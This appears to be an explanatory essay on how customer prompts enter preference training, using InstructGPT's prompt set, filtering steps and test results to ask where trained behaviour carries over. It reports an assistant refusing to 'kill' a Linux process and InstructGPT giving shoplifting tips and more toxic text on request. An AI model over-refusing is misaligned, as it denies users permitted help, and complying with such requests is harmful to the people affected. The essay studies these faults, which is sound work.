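# Customer prompts in preference training and where the trained behaviour holds

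## How prompts enter preference training

Preference training teaches a language model how to behave by rewarding some of its answers over others. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used for the first ChatGPT. Preference training comes after pretraining, the first phase, in which a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. A pretrained model can continue a passage but does not reliably answer a question. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, named George W. Bush and then continued with calendar entries and scraps of search data. Tülu 3 405B, which was trained further after pretraining, answered in two sentences and stopped.

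In early 2023, much of the interest in post-training, the stage after pretraining, was in RLHF. RLHF is now one of several steps. In *Rufus-Air*, a training recipe from Amazon, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put it last of eight stages, after others for mathematics, code, following instructions and using tools. Where a program can check an answer, for instance by running the code, they reward the model based on the result. They use RLHF for open-ended answers, which no program can mark right or wrong.

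All of this training needs requests for the model to answer. Each request is a prompt, and the collection is the prompt set. The prompt distribution is how often each kind of request appears in the set.

### The three stages

The standard recipe begins with supervised fine-tuning. Each prompt comes with a finished answer, called a demonstration, which the model learns to reproduce one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The prompt serves only as context, so the model learns what should follow a request of a certain kind. Chang and colleagues' data for this stage contained 44.5 billion tokens, but only the 27.0 billion in the assistant's turns counted towards the training signal. A person or a stronger model has to write every demonstration.

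Next, developers train a reward model, a second model that gives an answer a score. Here each prompt comes with two or more answers, and a judge marks which is better. Write x for the prompt, y_w for the answer the judge preferred and y_l for the other. Training adjusts the scores r so as to reduce

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores mean a 50% chance that the judge prefers the first answer, and a lead of two points means about 88%. Only the difference between two answers to the same prompt enters the formula, so a score has no meaning by itself. The preferred answers in one public dataset that Chang and colleagues examined averaged 17.06, and those in another averaged −4.23. They warn against ranking the datasets on those figures.

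The last stage is reinforcement learning. The developer draws a prompt from the prompt set, and the model in training, known as the policy, writes one or more answers. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In the standard setup, as Lambert explains, the policy's answer does not affect which prompt comes next.

Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations or fresh human judgements, so each prompt requires only the computing to answer and score it. Demonstrations and comparisons take people's time, and Lambert puts a fairly small contract for human comparisons at about half a million dollars. A company with a model already on the market also has a large stock of prompts in its customer traffic, the requests that users and client companies send. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*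 (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-documented case, OpenAI's use of customer prompts for InstructGPT.

Prompts can also be reused without their original answers. For their RLHF stage, Chang and colleagues took 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations in which people had compared pairs of answers. They used an openly available reward model to score the policy's answers, and trained on none of the dataset's answers or judgements.

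### What the training maximises

The objective of the reinforcement learning stage fits on one line:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

In words: find the policy whose answers score highest on average over the prompts, after a charge for moving away from the starting model.

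- x is a prompt and D is the prompt distribution; x ∼ D means that the developer draws x at random according to D.
- π is the policy, and π(y | x) is the probability that it gives answer y to prompt x.
- 𝔼 is an average. The outer one runs over prompts and the inner one over the policy's possible answers to each prompt.
- r(x, y) is the reward model's score for the answer.
- π_ref is the starting model, usually the result of supervised fine-tuning.
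- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's answers have moved from those of the starting model.
- β is a number the developer sets. A larger β holds the policy closer to the starting model.

Developers estimate the divergence for one prompt by sampling answers from the policy and averaging log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x). Suppose training raises an answer's probability from 1% to 10%. Each time the policy gives that answer, it contributes log 10, about 2.3, to the average, and with β at 0.1 the penalty is 0.23 points of reward. Developers apply the penalty because a reward model only approximates what people want. A policy trained on the score alone can drift into long, confident, unhelpful answers, or into repeating rare tokens that happen to score well. Most RLHF systems still used the penalty in 2026, according to Lambert.

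The developer chooses D, while the reward model in this formula comes from judgements and the starting model from earlier training. Ouyang and colleagues list D among their starting points, as a distribution of prompts on which "we want our model to produce aligned outputs". In practice D is a finite list. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, write the working version of the formula as a plain average over n prompts, so common kinds of request count for more than rare ones.

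Developers use this freedom partly because a reward model is dependable only on prompts somewhat like those it learned from. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on a family of models from the chip company NVIDIA, describes training that became unstable or collapsed when this stage included prompts unfamiliar to the reward model. The developers therefore reused a subset of the prompts used to train the reward model and dropped mathematics and competitive programming. In an early experiment, including mathematics prompts had lowered the score on AIME25, a competition mathematics test, by 2%.

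Chang and colleagues had the same difficulty with HelpSteer3, a public dataset with more varied tasks than HH-RLHF. Their reward model could not score the HelpSteer3 prompts consistently. Reward rose slowly, while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse, so they went back to HH-RLHF. To address this problem, Apple's developers trained a separate reward model only to choose prompts (*Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, 2025). From each group of prompts with similar meanings, they kept those on which this model's predictions agreed best with the preference labels.

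Choosing within neighbourhoods probably preserves some spread of topics. The choices in *Nemotron-Cascade* and *Rufus-Air* seem more to reduce coverage in order to get reliable scores. Coverage is the extent to which the training prompts include the kinds of request the model will later receive. So even a developer who could get any prompt would have a reason to leave out the strange ones.

### An ordinary request and a harmful one

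In one invented prompt, a user asks for a two-sentence summary of an email from a supplier. In another, a user asks for a text message to trick their grandmother into revealing her bank password.

In supervised fine-tuning, a writer supplies a good summary of the email and a refusal of the password request, perhaps with an explanation. At the reward model stage, a judge compares two summaries and marks down the one that leaves out the delivery date. The same judge compares two replies to the password request, one containing the message and one declining, and prefers the refusal if the instructions call for it.

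In reinforcement learning, the policy might write sixteen answers to each prompt. Chang and colleagues use GRPO, an algorithm that compares each answer with the others written for the same prompt. A summary that scores above its group's average becomes more likely, and so does a refusal of the password request. But if all sixteen answers comply with that request, the algorithm has no refusal to reinforce. The earlier demonstrations matter because they make refusals common enough to appear among the answers.

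After this training, the model has practised on one fraudulent request, in one wording and one language. Refusal generalization refers to whether it also declines requests that differ in wording, language or setting.

Training can also cause over-refusal, where a model declines harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. In Lambert's example, a user asked how to "kill" a Linux process (stop a running program), and the assistant replied that it could not help to harm Linux processes "or any other living being". Such answers were common in 2023, when models reacted to single words. Lambert does not blame reinforcement learning itself. The balance between caution and help depends on the guidelines for choosing training data, and also on the standing instructions that a deployed model receives. The accepted remedy is to change the training data. For the example of the grandmother's bank password,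 that would mean adding similar but harmless prompts, such as a request for help explaining password scams to her.

Harmful prompts for training often come from red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find where it behaves badly. Developers can add these prompts to the prompt set or hold them back as a test.

Besides customer traffic, prompts can come from red teams, paid writers, language models and public chat logs. Paid writers compose prompts to order. Lambert counts this among the main remaining uses of human data and says such prompts "dictate the training distribution of topics for the model". Language models produce synthetic prompts by working from a few examples or altering existing requests. Public chat logs contain real conversations from open websites such as Arena, where visitors compare the answers of anonymous models.

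### Prompts, judges and instructions

Preference training involves three decisions that are easy to confuse: which prompts to use, who judges the answers, and what the judges should reward. A developer can change any one of these without changing the others. Chang and colleagues kept the prompts of HH-RLHF but replaced its human judges with a reward model. Another team could keep both the prompts and the judges but tell the judges to put accuracy above friendliness.

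The distinction matters when diagnosing a fault. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT sometimes accepted a false assumption in a question, and they suspected that too few training prompts contained one. They also noticed that it hedged on simple questions, and they suspected this was because their instructions told the judges to reward humility about what the model knows. They tested neither explanation. If both are right, more prompts with false assumptions would help with the first fault but do little for the hedging.

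Customers can judge answers as well as supply prompts, and many chat products let them do so with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Lambert relays a question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the same person should write the prompt and judge the answer. The concern is sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. A company that takes only prompts from its customers avoids this problem but still has to decide who will judge the answers and by what standard.

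### Beyond the prompt set

No prompt set contains every request a model will meet, so developers always rely on some carry-over from the prompts they have. For a simplified reward model, Li and colleagues prove that the trained policy's shortfall from the best possible policy shrinks at least about as fast as 1/√n as the number of prompts n grows, so four times as many prompts halve the bound. The proof requires that, as the prompt set grows, the features of its prompts and answers come to fill the space of features that matter. A stricter condition, that the prompts cover this space completely, often fails in practice, they say, because prompts are not diverse enough. The proof also assumes that the training prompts are a random sample of the requests the model will face. Customer traffic may be a fair sample of next month's customer traffic, but it is a poor sample of what a determined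 attacker will type or what the model will meet in a job nobody has yet given it.

Still, the effects of training do spread beyond the training prompts. Chang and colleagues trained on HH-RLHF prompts and tested on Arena-Hard v2, a set of difficult requests from a different source. Over the RLHF stage, the model's win rate against an older GPT-4 rose from 38.6% to 53.0% in creative writing. An AI model judged the answers, and a better manner of answering may simply transfer easily. Harmlessness was a stated aim of this stage, yet none of the benchmarks they list tests harmful requests. The gain in creative writing doesn't show whether the model would refuse to help with a kind of fraud it had never seen, in a language it had rarely trained on, while it had access to somebody's email. It is therefore unclear where the trained behaviour will hold if customers choose the prompts.

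## InstructGPT: a model trained on its customers' prompts

InstructGPT was a family of models that OpenAI trained from GPT-3, its large pretrained language model. Customers sent text to GPT-3 through an API and received only a continuation, so they had to write each task as the opening of a document. Someone who wanted a name for a son would type "Baby name ideas for a boy", list Alfred and Theo, and leave the third line for the model to fill. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the first InstructGPT models went live in January 2021, and InstructGPT was the default on the API a year later. Ouyang and colleagues published counts of the training prompts by source, use and language, and InstructGPT is still the most openly documented case of training on customers' prompts.

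### Building the prompt set

The researchers wanted instructions from customers, but customers rarely gave GPT-3 any because it did not follow them well. So contractors, known as labelers, wrote the first prompts. For some, they made up any task they liked. For others, they wrote an instruction with several worked examples. They based a third group on uses people had described when applying for access to the API. To protect the applicants, a separate labeler first rewrote the applications as vague, general tasks.

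The researchers trained a first model on these prompts with supervised fine-tuning alone and put it on the Playground, a web page where customers could type to a model directly. The prompts for later training came mainly from what customers typed there.

The researchers used prompts from the Playground and none from customers' finished products. This created a selection effect, meaning that the way the prompts were gathered made them differ from requests as a whole. Informed consent was easier to get on the Playground, where an alert appeared whenever a user switched to an InstructGPT model, warning that prompts could be used for training. OpenAI also told developers in a Slack channel. People using a customer's finished app would have seen neither notice. The training prompts therefore came largely from people trying out the model or building something with it.

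The researchers then cleaned the set in several steps.

- They took out personal information. Ouyang and colleagues describe dropping the prompts that contained any, while OpenAI describes annotators deleting the information itself.
- They removed near-duplicates by looking for prompts with the same long opening. A company that pasted a thousand product reviews under one fixed instruction would have kept only a few of those prompts, or one.
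- They capped each contributor at about 200 prompts. Ouyang and colleagues describe this limit once as per user and once as per organisation. If it applied to users, a large firm could have supplied several times as many.
- They divided the prompts into training, validation and test sets by contributor, so that no customer appeared in both training and testing.

The deduplication and the cap were meant to keep the uses diverse. They gave heavy users and repeated templates a smaller share of the prompt set than they had of the traffic. The cap probably affected few customers, since the average customer in the reinforcement learning set contributed only about six prompts. Neither step could add kinds of requests that were missing from the traffic.

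The three training stages drew on labelers and customers in very different proportions:

| Training stage | Prompts written by labelers | Prompts typed by customers |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 |

Labelers wrote 89% of the prompts in the first stage, though this figure overstates how many separate tasks they invented. When a labeler wrote one instruction with several examples, the researchers turned it into several training items by varying which examples appeared. At the reward model stage, labelers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Customers supplied 80% of the reward model prompts and all of the prompts used in reinforcement learning.

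### What customers asked for

Labelers sorted the reward model prompts into ten uses. The reinforcement learning prompts had a similar mix.

| Use | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Generation (writing new text) | 45.6% |
| Open question answering | 12.4% |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% |
| Chat | 8.4% |
| Rewriting | 6.6% |
| Summarization | 4.2% |
| Classification | 3.5% |
| Other | 3.5% |
| Closed question answering (from a supplied text) | 2.6% |
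| Extraction | 1.9% |

The researchers wrote fictional examples modelled on the real prompts. These include requests to write a Facebook advertisement aimed at parents, to write a story in which a bear goes to the beach and befriends a seal, and to extract all the place names from a news article.

An automatic classifier labelled about 96% of the data as English. The researchers thought the true share might be 99% or more, because the classifier made mistakes. The rest included prompts in many languages, such as Spanish, Chinese, Swahili and Tibetan.

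Labelers also marked 26.3% of the prompts in the reward model's training data as containing an explicit constraint unrelated to safety, such as a limit on the answer's length. They marked 7.7% as asking for opinionated content, 1.1% as asking for a moral judgement and 0.4% as containing an explicit safety constraint. They marked 6.9% as having sensitive content, compared with only 0.9% of the supervised fine-tuning prompts.

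These shares are rough, because the list of features changed during the project and labelers did not check every prompt for each one. Ouyang and colleagues give no such figures for the reinforcement learning prompts. "Sensitive" is also much broader than "harmful". In the researchers' test for labeling applicants, the word covered anything likely to provoke strong negative feelings, including political content. If labelers used it the same way here, many of the sensitive prompts were requests a model should answer.

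### Results on new customers' prompts

The main test used prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to training. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. When the researchers put an introduction before each of GPT-3's prompts to nudge it into following instructions, labelers still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. The researchers had picked the introduction after two of them each spent an hour looking for good ones. The largest InstructGPT model had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but labelers preferred even a version with 1.3 billion to the full GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

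On tasks where the answer should rely only on a supplied text, such as summaries, InstructGPT added unsupported information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Labelers who had produced no training data also preferred InstructGPT, and the preference held on the less instruction-like prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

These results are good evidence that the training carried over to new customers. But the test prompts came from the same service as the training prompts, so most of those customers probably wanted kinds of help that the training had already covered.

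The researchers also compared InstructGPT with versions of GPT-3 that they trained on FLAN and T0, two large collections of public language tasks with instructions. Each version was trained on about a million examples. On customers' prompts, labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this partly to the public datasets' emphasis on tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering. Those two tasks made up only about 18% of customers' use, while open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. The researchers also say the public tasks varied less in the ways that mattered to real users.

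The models in that comparison differ in more than their prompts, because InstructGPT was also trained with a reward model and reinforcement learning. A closer comparison is with the version of GPT-3 that had only supervised fine-tuning, on roughly 13,000 prompts. Against this model, the FLAN version won 29.8% of the time and the T0 version 26.8%. Fine-tuning on a small, relevant set therefore worked better than fine-tuning on either of two sets that were dozens of times larger.

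Labelers had written most of those 13,000 prompts, so customers' prompts alone may not explain this. Some of the labelers' prompts followed the uses described in API applications, and people had written all the answers with a user in mind. The comparison is therefore strong evidence for training on the kinds of task that customers bring, but weaker evidence on whether customers have to write the prompts themselves.

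### Code and other languages

The researchers noticed that InstructGPT could follow some instructions that were very rare in its training. They asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with more story assignments, also in French, while InstructGPT wrote the story. When they asked in Swedish, InstructGPT wrote a story mostly in English. They also asked what a list in a short program was for. GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options, while InstructGPT gave a nearly correct explanation.

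The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate the behaviour, but they did not pick out the best answers or measure how often the behaviour occurred. GPT-3 could also do these tasks with more careful prompting, and it answered the programming question about half the time.

There are at least two possible explanations for the carry-over. Long Ouyang was unsure of the cause but suspected the diversity of customers' uses, according to *OpenAI's InstructGPT* (Andresen, 2022), a write-up of a talk for Scale AI, which supplied some of the labelers. OpenAI's more general explanation is that the training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. The training used less than 2% as much computing and data as pretraining, so it had limited power to teach new skills. On this account, GPT-3 had already learned French, and the new training taught it to treat a request as a task. The two explanations are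 compatible, and varied prompts may teach a model that this lesson applies everywhere. The researchers did not test this by training on a narrower set of prompts.

Results on TruthfulQA, a public set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, provide some evidence that the trained behaviour carries over. Human judges found that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers more often than GPT-3, even without an instruction to be truthful. Ouyang and colleagues call the improvement small but significant. The exception was the 1.3-billion-parameter model, which did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

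Training on customers' prompts also made the model worse at some other tasks. On a test of translation from French to English, GPT-3 scored 38.9 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations that runs from 0 to 100. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the score to 36.9, and reinforcement learning on customers' prompts reduced it to 24.2. Reading comprehension also got worse. Part of the loss may be due to format, since scoring stopped at the first line break and would have penalised a chattier answer. Still, a model can get worse at translating from French even as it gets better at following instructions in French.

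The researchers reduced the damage by adding a term to the training objective:

$$+\;\gamma\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi(x)\big]$$

Here x is a piece of text from the pretraining data, π(x) is the probability the model gives it, and γ sets how much this term counts. The term rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text well while it learns from customers' prompts. The French translation score recovered to 34.3, and labelers liked the answers about as much as before. Raising β, the penalty for moving away from the starting model, worked less well because it lowered the reward substantially and never fully restored reading comprehension. The final InstructGPT models were therefore also trained on pretraining text, which is much broader than what customers typed.

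### Where the behaviour failed

The researchers asked InstructGPT why it is important to eat socks after meditating. It replied that there were many theories, including that a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. The researchers suspected that the training data had too few such false premises, and thought that collecting prompts designed to expose the fault could reduce it dramatically. They did not publish a count of the false premises in the training set, so readers cannot check how scarce they were.

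InstructGPT also had trouble when a prompt set several constraints at once, for example by asking for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. A lack of such prompts in training is a less obvious explanation here, because more than a quarter of the reward model's training prompts contained some explicit constraint. Prompts with several may have been much rarer, though. Some constraints, like writing a summary in an exact number of sentences, were hard for language models at the time.

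For toxic language, the outcome depended on what the user asked for. The researchers gave the models the beginnings of sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, a public test set, and an automatic tool scored how toxic the continuations were. A higher score is worse. These are the results for the largest models:

| Instruction given | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Be polite, respectful and unbiased | 0.233 | 0.196 |
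| Be as biased and offensive as possible | 0.285 | 0.400 |

The researchers deliberately included many toxic openings, so the scores are higher than they would be in normal use, but the differences between the models are still informative. InstructGPT followed instructions about tone more closely than GPT-3 did, whether it was told to be respectful or toxic. Without such an instruction, it was no less toxic than GPT-3. Safety constraints appeared in only 0.4% of the reward model's training prompts, so InstructGPT probably learned to be respectful on request from following instructions in general. That would also explain why it was more toxic when told to be.

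Ouyang and colleagues write that perhaps the greatest limitation of their models is that they usually follow an instruction even if it could cause harm. When the researchers asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, InstructGPT suggested targeting quiet areas, switching bar codes and bribing an employee. GPT-3 only produced more questions similar to the original.

The test on customers' prompts did not show this. Labelers recorded whether answers contained sexual or violent content, encouraged abuse or denigrated a protected group. OpenAI reports that such answers were equally rare from both models, too rare to show a significant difference. Earlier in the project, labelers had also judged whether answers were potentially harmful, but OpenAI dropped that question because it required too much guessing about how someone would use the text. A developer who looked only at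 customers' ordinary requests could have concluded that InstructGPT was about as safe as GPT-3.

### Too few prompts, or different instructions?

The labelers' instructions may partly explain the grocery store answer. During training, the researchers told labelers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, though they reversed the order for the final evaluation. A labeler who followed the training instructions could rank a useful guide to shoplifting above a refusal. The model may also have never learned to decline because customers seldom asked for help with crimes, but the published details do not support this as the whole explanation. More prompts about shoplifting, judged in the same way, would have given the model more practice at complying.

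If the 6.9% share of sensitive prompts holds across the reward model's training set, the set contained about 2,300 of them. Even if only a small fraction were harmful requests, labelers would have had some chances to reward refusals if their instructions had called for it.

The researchers chose this policy knowingly. They wanted models that could refuse, but they saw that risks differ between applications and worried about over-refusal. Someone might want toxic text, for example, to train a program that detects it. The researchers left the problem for later work.

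The toxicity scores fit this explanation. When told to be offensive, the largest model scored 0.256 after supervised fine-tuning, slightly below GPT-3. After reinforcement learning without the added pretraining term, it scored 0.427. So the increase came when the model was trained with a reward model built on rankings that put helpfulness first. However, the smallest model's score barely rose, and the two stages used different prompts as well as different methods.

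The scarcity of sensitive prompts may still have contributed at the first stage, where the demonstrations have to supply the refusals that reinforcement learning later strengthens. If 0.9% of the supervised fine-tuning prompts were sensitive, the set would have had a little over a hundred of them, and fewer harmful ones. The researchers did not run the experiment needed to separate the two causes, which would have kept the prompts fixed and had labelers rank the answers again with harmlessness first.

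For GPT-4, OpenAI changed the instructions and told contractors to reward refusals of certain kinds of request (*GPT-4 Technical Report*, 2023). According to the report, the model became significantly safer but remained brittle and sometimes misbehaved on prompts where the labelers' instructions had been underspecified. This supports the view that instructions matter, although GPT-4 differed from InstructGPT in many other ways. OpenAI also used a GPT-4 classifier to give extra reward on a subset of the training prompts, including for answering requests known to be safe.

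Even with better instructions, training needs suitable prompts. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) points out that comparison data must cover every instruction and keep them in balance, or the reward model will not learn the intended behaviour. In that project, a reward model trained on the original human data scored needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers, and the researchers had to repair the data. A rule about medical advice, for example, has no effect on training if the prompts include no requests for it. If nearly all the medical prompts call for a refusal, the model may learn to refuse too often.

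The instructions to labelers are the better-supported explanation for InstructGPT's compliance with harmful requests. Scarcity of relevant training prompts is a more plausible explanation for its acceptance of false premises, but the instructions could also have contributed. A labeler who ranks helpfulness above truthfulness might prefer an answer that accepts the premise of the question about socks.

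### Whose preferences the model learned

Ouyang and colleagues give four answers to whom they were aligning the model to. The first is the labelers, who wrote the demonstrations and ranked the model's answers. There were about 40 of them, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (2023), a survey of the field, found that most studies likewise relied on fewer than 100 people, overwhelmingly English-speaking workers based in the United States. InstructGPT's labelers were more varied in nationality. Of the 19 who answered a questionnaire, 22% were Filipino, 22% were Bangladeshi and 17% were American.

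The researchers checked whether the model had learned only the tastes of particular labelers. They divided the labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of the labelers they were trained on 72.4% of the time and those of the fifth group 69.6% of the time. The drop in accuracy is small, but all the labelers came through the same hiring process.

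The second answer is the researchers, who wrote the labelers' instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. They also decided to put helpfulness first, which probably affected the model's response to harmful requests more than any single labeler's opinion did.

The third answer is OpenAI's customers, whose prompts determined the tasks the model was trained on. The researchers were therefore "implicitly aligning to what customers think is valuable" and sometimes to what the customers' own users valued. These interests can conflict. A company might want a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible, while those people might prefer to finish quickly. The labelers could not see where an answer would appear or whom it would affect.

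Customers had limited influence because they did not rank answers. A company's wish to keep people on its platform could affect the training only if it showed in a prompt, such as a request for text that would hold a reader's attention. A labeler would then judge the answers by how well they met that request. Customers had more influence through what their prompts left out. If none of them asked about a subject or wrote in a certain language, the labelers and researchers had no customer prompts to teach the model how to respond.

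Fourth, Ouyang and colleagues accept that these customers did not represent all users of language models, let alone everyone the models affect. For most of the project, OpenAI chose API users from a waitlist. The first people on it were OpenAI employees, which tilted the group towards the company's own networks. Ouyang and colleagues do not claim that customers, labelers or researchers are the right source of preferences. They raise the possibility of training models that can adapt to the values of different groups, though somebody would still have to decide which groups to include. People who never use a model can also be harmed by it. The grandmother whose grandchild wants a message to trick her out of her bank password has a strong interest in the model's answer, but she would not have been submitting prompts through the Playground.

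## What customer traffic contains and what is removed before training

InstructGPT's customers came from a waitlist. By August 2026, more than a billion people were using ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), and they ask for rather different things. A developer can use only part of what people type into such a service as prompts, because some accounts are excluded, some users have opted out, and filters remove more.

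### What people ask for now

*How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a study by OpenAI and academic economists, sorted messages from individual accounts by topic. Practical guidance (such as tutoring and how-to advice), seeking information and writing together made up nearly 80% of conversations. Programming accounted for 4.2% of messages in June 2025. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% during the study period, according to a summary by the research institute Harvard D3. The share of work messages kept falling until at least December 2025, according to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026).

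OpenAI now updates these figures regularly. Its *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages up to September 2026 from the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans only. It excludes business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding product, and OpenAI warns that the data probably underrepresents business and technical uses. The same three topics were still the most common in August 2026.

The languages have changed more than the topics. InstructGPT's data was almost entirely in English. By June 2026, more than half of ChatGPT's active users wrote mainly in another language, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026).

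Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a different mix of customers. In the June edition of its Economic Index, a series of studies of how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations by what the user got from them. The sample came from the chat app and Cowork, a product for longer tasks. Explanations were the most common result, at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. Code and other technical work made up about a sixth. Roughly 35% of these conversations were personal on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends, so work makes up a larger share of Claude's use than of ChatGPT's use by individuals.

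Claude's traffic is also a poor sample of the world's work. Computing and mathematical jobs account for about 30% of usage but 4% of employment in the United States, while jobs in transport, food preparation and construction seldom appear. But the range of tasks seems to be widening. In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) found that the ten most common tasks made up 19% of traffic on Claude.ai, the chat service, down from 24% in the previous edition.

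High-stakes requests are common in Claude's everyday traffic. In spring 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups study its usage data, and one of them, a Stanford laboratory, looked for work that affects other people or is hard to undo. Anthropic (2026) reports that users gave Claude such work in over half of the conversations, often as legal or financial questions.

### How much of the traffic is hostile

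The companies' figures sort messages by topic and purpose, not by whether they are harmful, but public chat logs give a rough idea of the harmful share. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) released a million conversations from people who had used ChatGPT through a free site and agreed to share what they typed. The log covers 68 languages, and English makes up a little over half of it. About 62% of a sample of English conversations were creative or assisted writing. Between them, two automatic tools flagged more than 10% of the users' messages as toxic.

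LMSYS-Chat-1M is a similar log of a million conversations with 25 models, gathered from Arena and an earlier demonstration site. The conversations span 154 languages, though most are in English, and programming is a common topic. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged about 5% of them.

Neither figure measures the share of hostile requests. Much of the flagged text is sexual, and asking for an erotic story isn't hostile. The tools can also miss hostile requests that contain no offensive language. For example, they would probably not flag a request for a friendly text message asking a grandmother to confirm her bank password.

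The people who use a free research site may also differ from a company's customers. Anthropic had its outside researchers test their questions on WildChat before applying them to Claude's traffic. Some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories for Claude conversations, because WildChat leans towards casual and creative use.

Hostile requests do reach the companies' own products. The outside studies of Claude found categories in which people sought guidance on prohibited activities. Anthropic shared most of these categories with the researchers but altered or removed those that described how users got round its safeguards, which affected less than 5% of the conversations in each study. Anthropic also tests for election misuse with 300 harmful requests, which it says it based on patterns in real use (Anthropic, 2026).

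Even if only a small share of requests are hostile, a large log can contain many of them. If one request in ten thousand were an attempt at fraud, a log of a hundred million requests would contain ten thousand attempts. A developer with a large service may therefore have many hostile prompts in storage but very few in its prompt set, depending on how it selects prompts from the log.

Published usage figures probably understate both rare and hostile requests. To protect individuals, Anthropic's tool for studying conversations shows a topic only if enough different users raised it. OpenAI left banned users out of its June 2026 figures on how people's use grows over time, and people who ask for prohibited help are more likely to be banned. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) points out that the companies' recent usage reports never mention erotic content, although researchers find it in WildChat.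 The companies may have counted it under a broader heading. Outsiders can't check, because "there is no independent source to corroborate it", the researcher Anka Reuel told Guo in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*. Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, which pools seven sets of conversations that users agreed to share.

### From log to prompt set

Each step between the log and the prompt set can change the mix. Let T(k) be the share of requests of kind k in customer traffic, and s(k) the fraction of those requests that survive every step. The share of that kind in the prompt set is then

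$$D(k) = \frac{T(k)\,s(k)}{\sum_j T(j)\,s(j)}$$

where the sum runs over all kinds of request. A step that removes 90% of everything leaves the shares as they were, and only uneven removal changes them. Suppose 5% of requests are of the kind a moderation tool flags, and the developer removes nine in ten of those and nothing else. The flagged kind falls to 0.5 out of the remaining 95.5, or about 0.5% of the prompt set.

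The first selection happens before anything is logged, because people who never use the product send no requests. The next selection depends on the type of account.

In March 2023 OpenAI stopped training on data sent through its API, the source of InstructGPT's prompts, unless the customer agreed to it. Under its 2025 terms, OpenAI could train on chats from individual accounts unless the user opted out, but it excluded business accounts by default. In August 2025 Anthropic asked users of its consumer service to accept or decline training on their chats, with the setting on by default. Business and API customers were exempt. Google's 2025 terms allowed it to use chats in the Gemini app if the user kept activity saving on. Google could also use developers' prompts from the free version of the Gemini API to improve its products, but not those from the paid version.

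Under these rules, an office worker's request for a summary of the supplier's email normally doesn't become a training prompt if it comes through a company account, but it might if the same person asks from a personal account at home. The fraudster who wants the grandmother's password is probably using a personal account too.

InstructGPT's prompt set was full of commercial tasks, but on today's chat services, excluding business data removes commercial requests first. Most of what remains on ChatGPT's individual plans has nothing to do with work. The same thing is happening to coding on a smaller scale. Anthropic found that coding tasks were moving from Claude.ai to the API, which leaves less coding in the chats that Anthropic may train on, even if people use Claude for more coding overall. A company can make up the difference with prompts from other sources.

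Opting out also removes a user's requests. None of the three companies has published a comparison of requests from users who opt out and users who don't. Someone planning a fraud has a reason to opt out, as does a doctor with a question about a patient or a lawyer with a confidential contract. If such people opt out more often than other users, the prompt set loses both hostile requests and careful professional ones.

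Customer prompts can also enter training through feedback. Anthropic says the training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, may include "user data from feedback or bug reports" as well as data that users have explicitly permitted for training. People tend to report a bug when something has gone wrong, so feedback and bug reports probably include more of the requests that the model handled badly.

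### What the filters take out

Privacy filters come next in many pipelines. *AI Fiction in the Wild* observes that WildChat users included personal details in their conversations even though they had agreed to make the logs public. A developer can delete the details and keep the request, or drop the whole request. The choice affects coverage because some requests, such as a letter to a landlord or a question about test results, contain personal details far more often than others, such as a question about a poem. If a developer drops whole requests, medical and legal questions will make up a smaller share of the prompt set than of the traffic.

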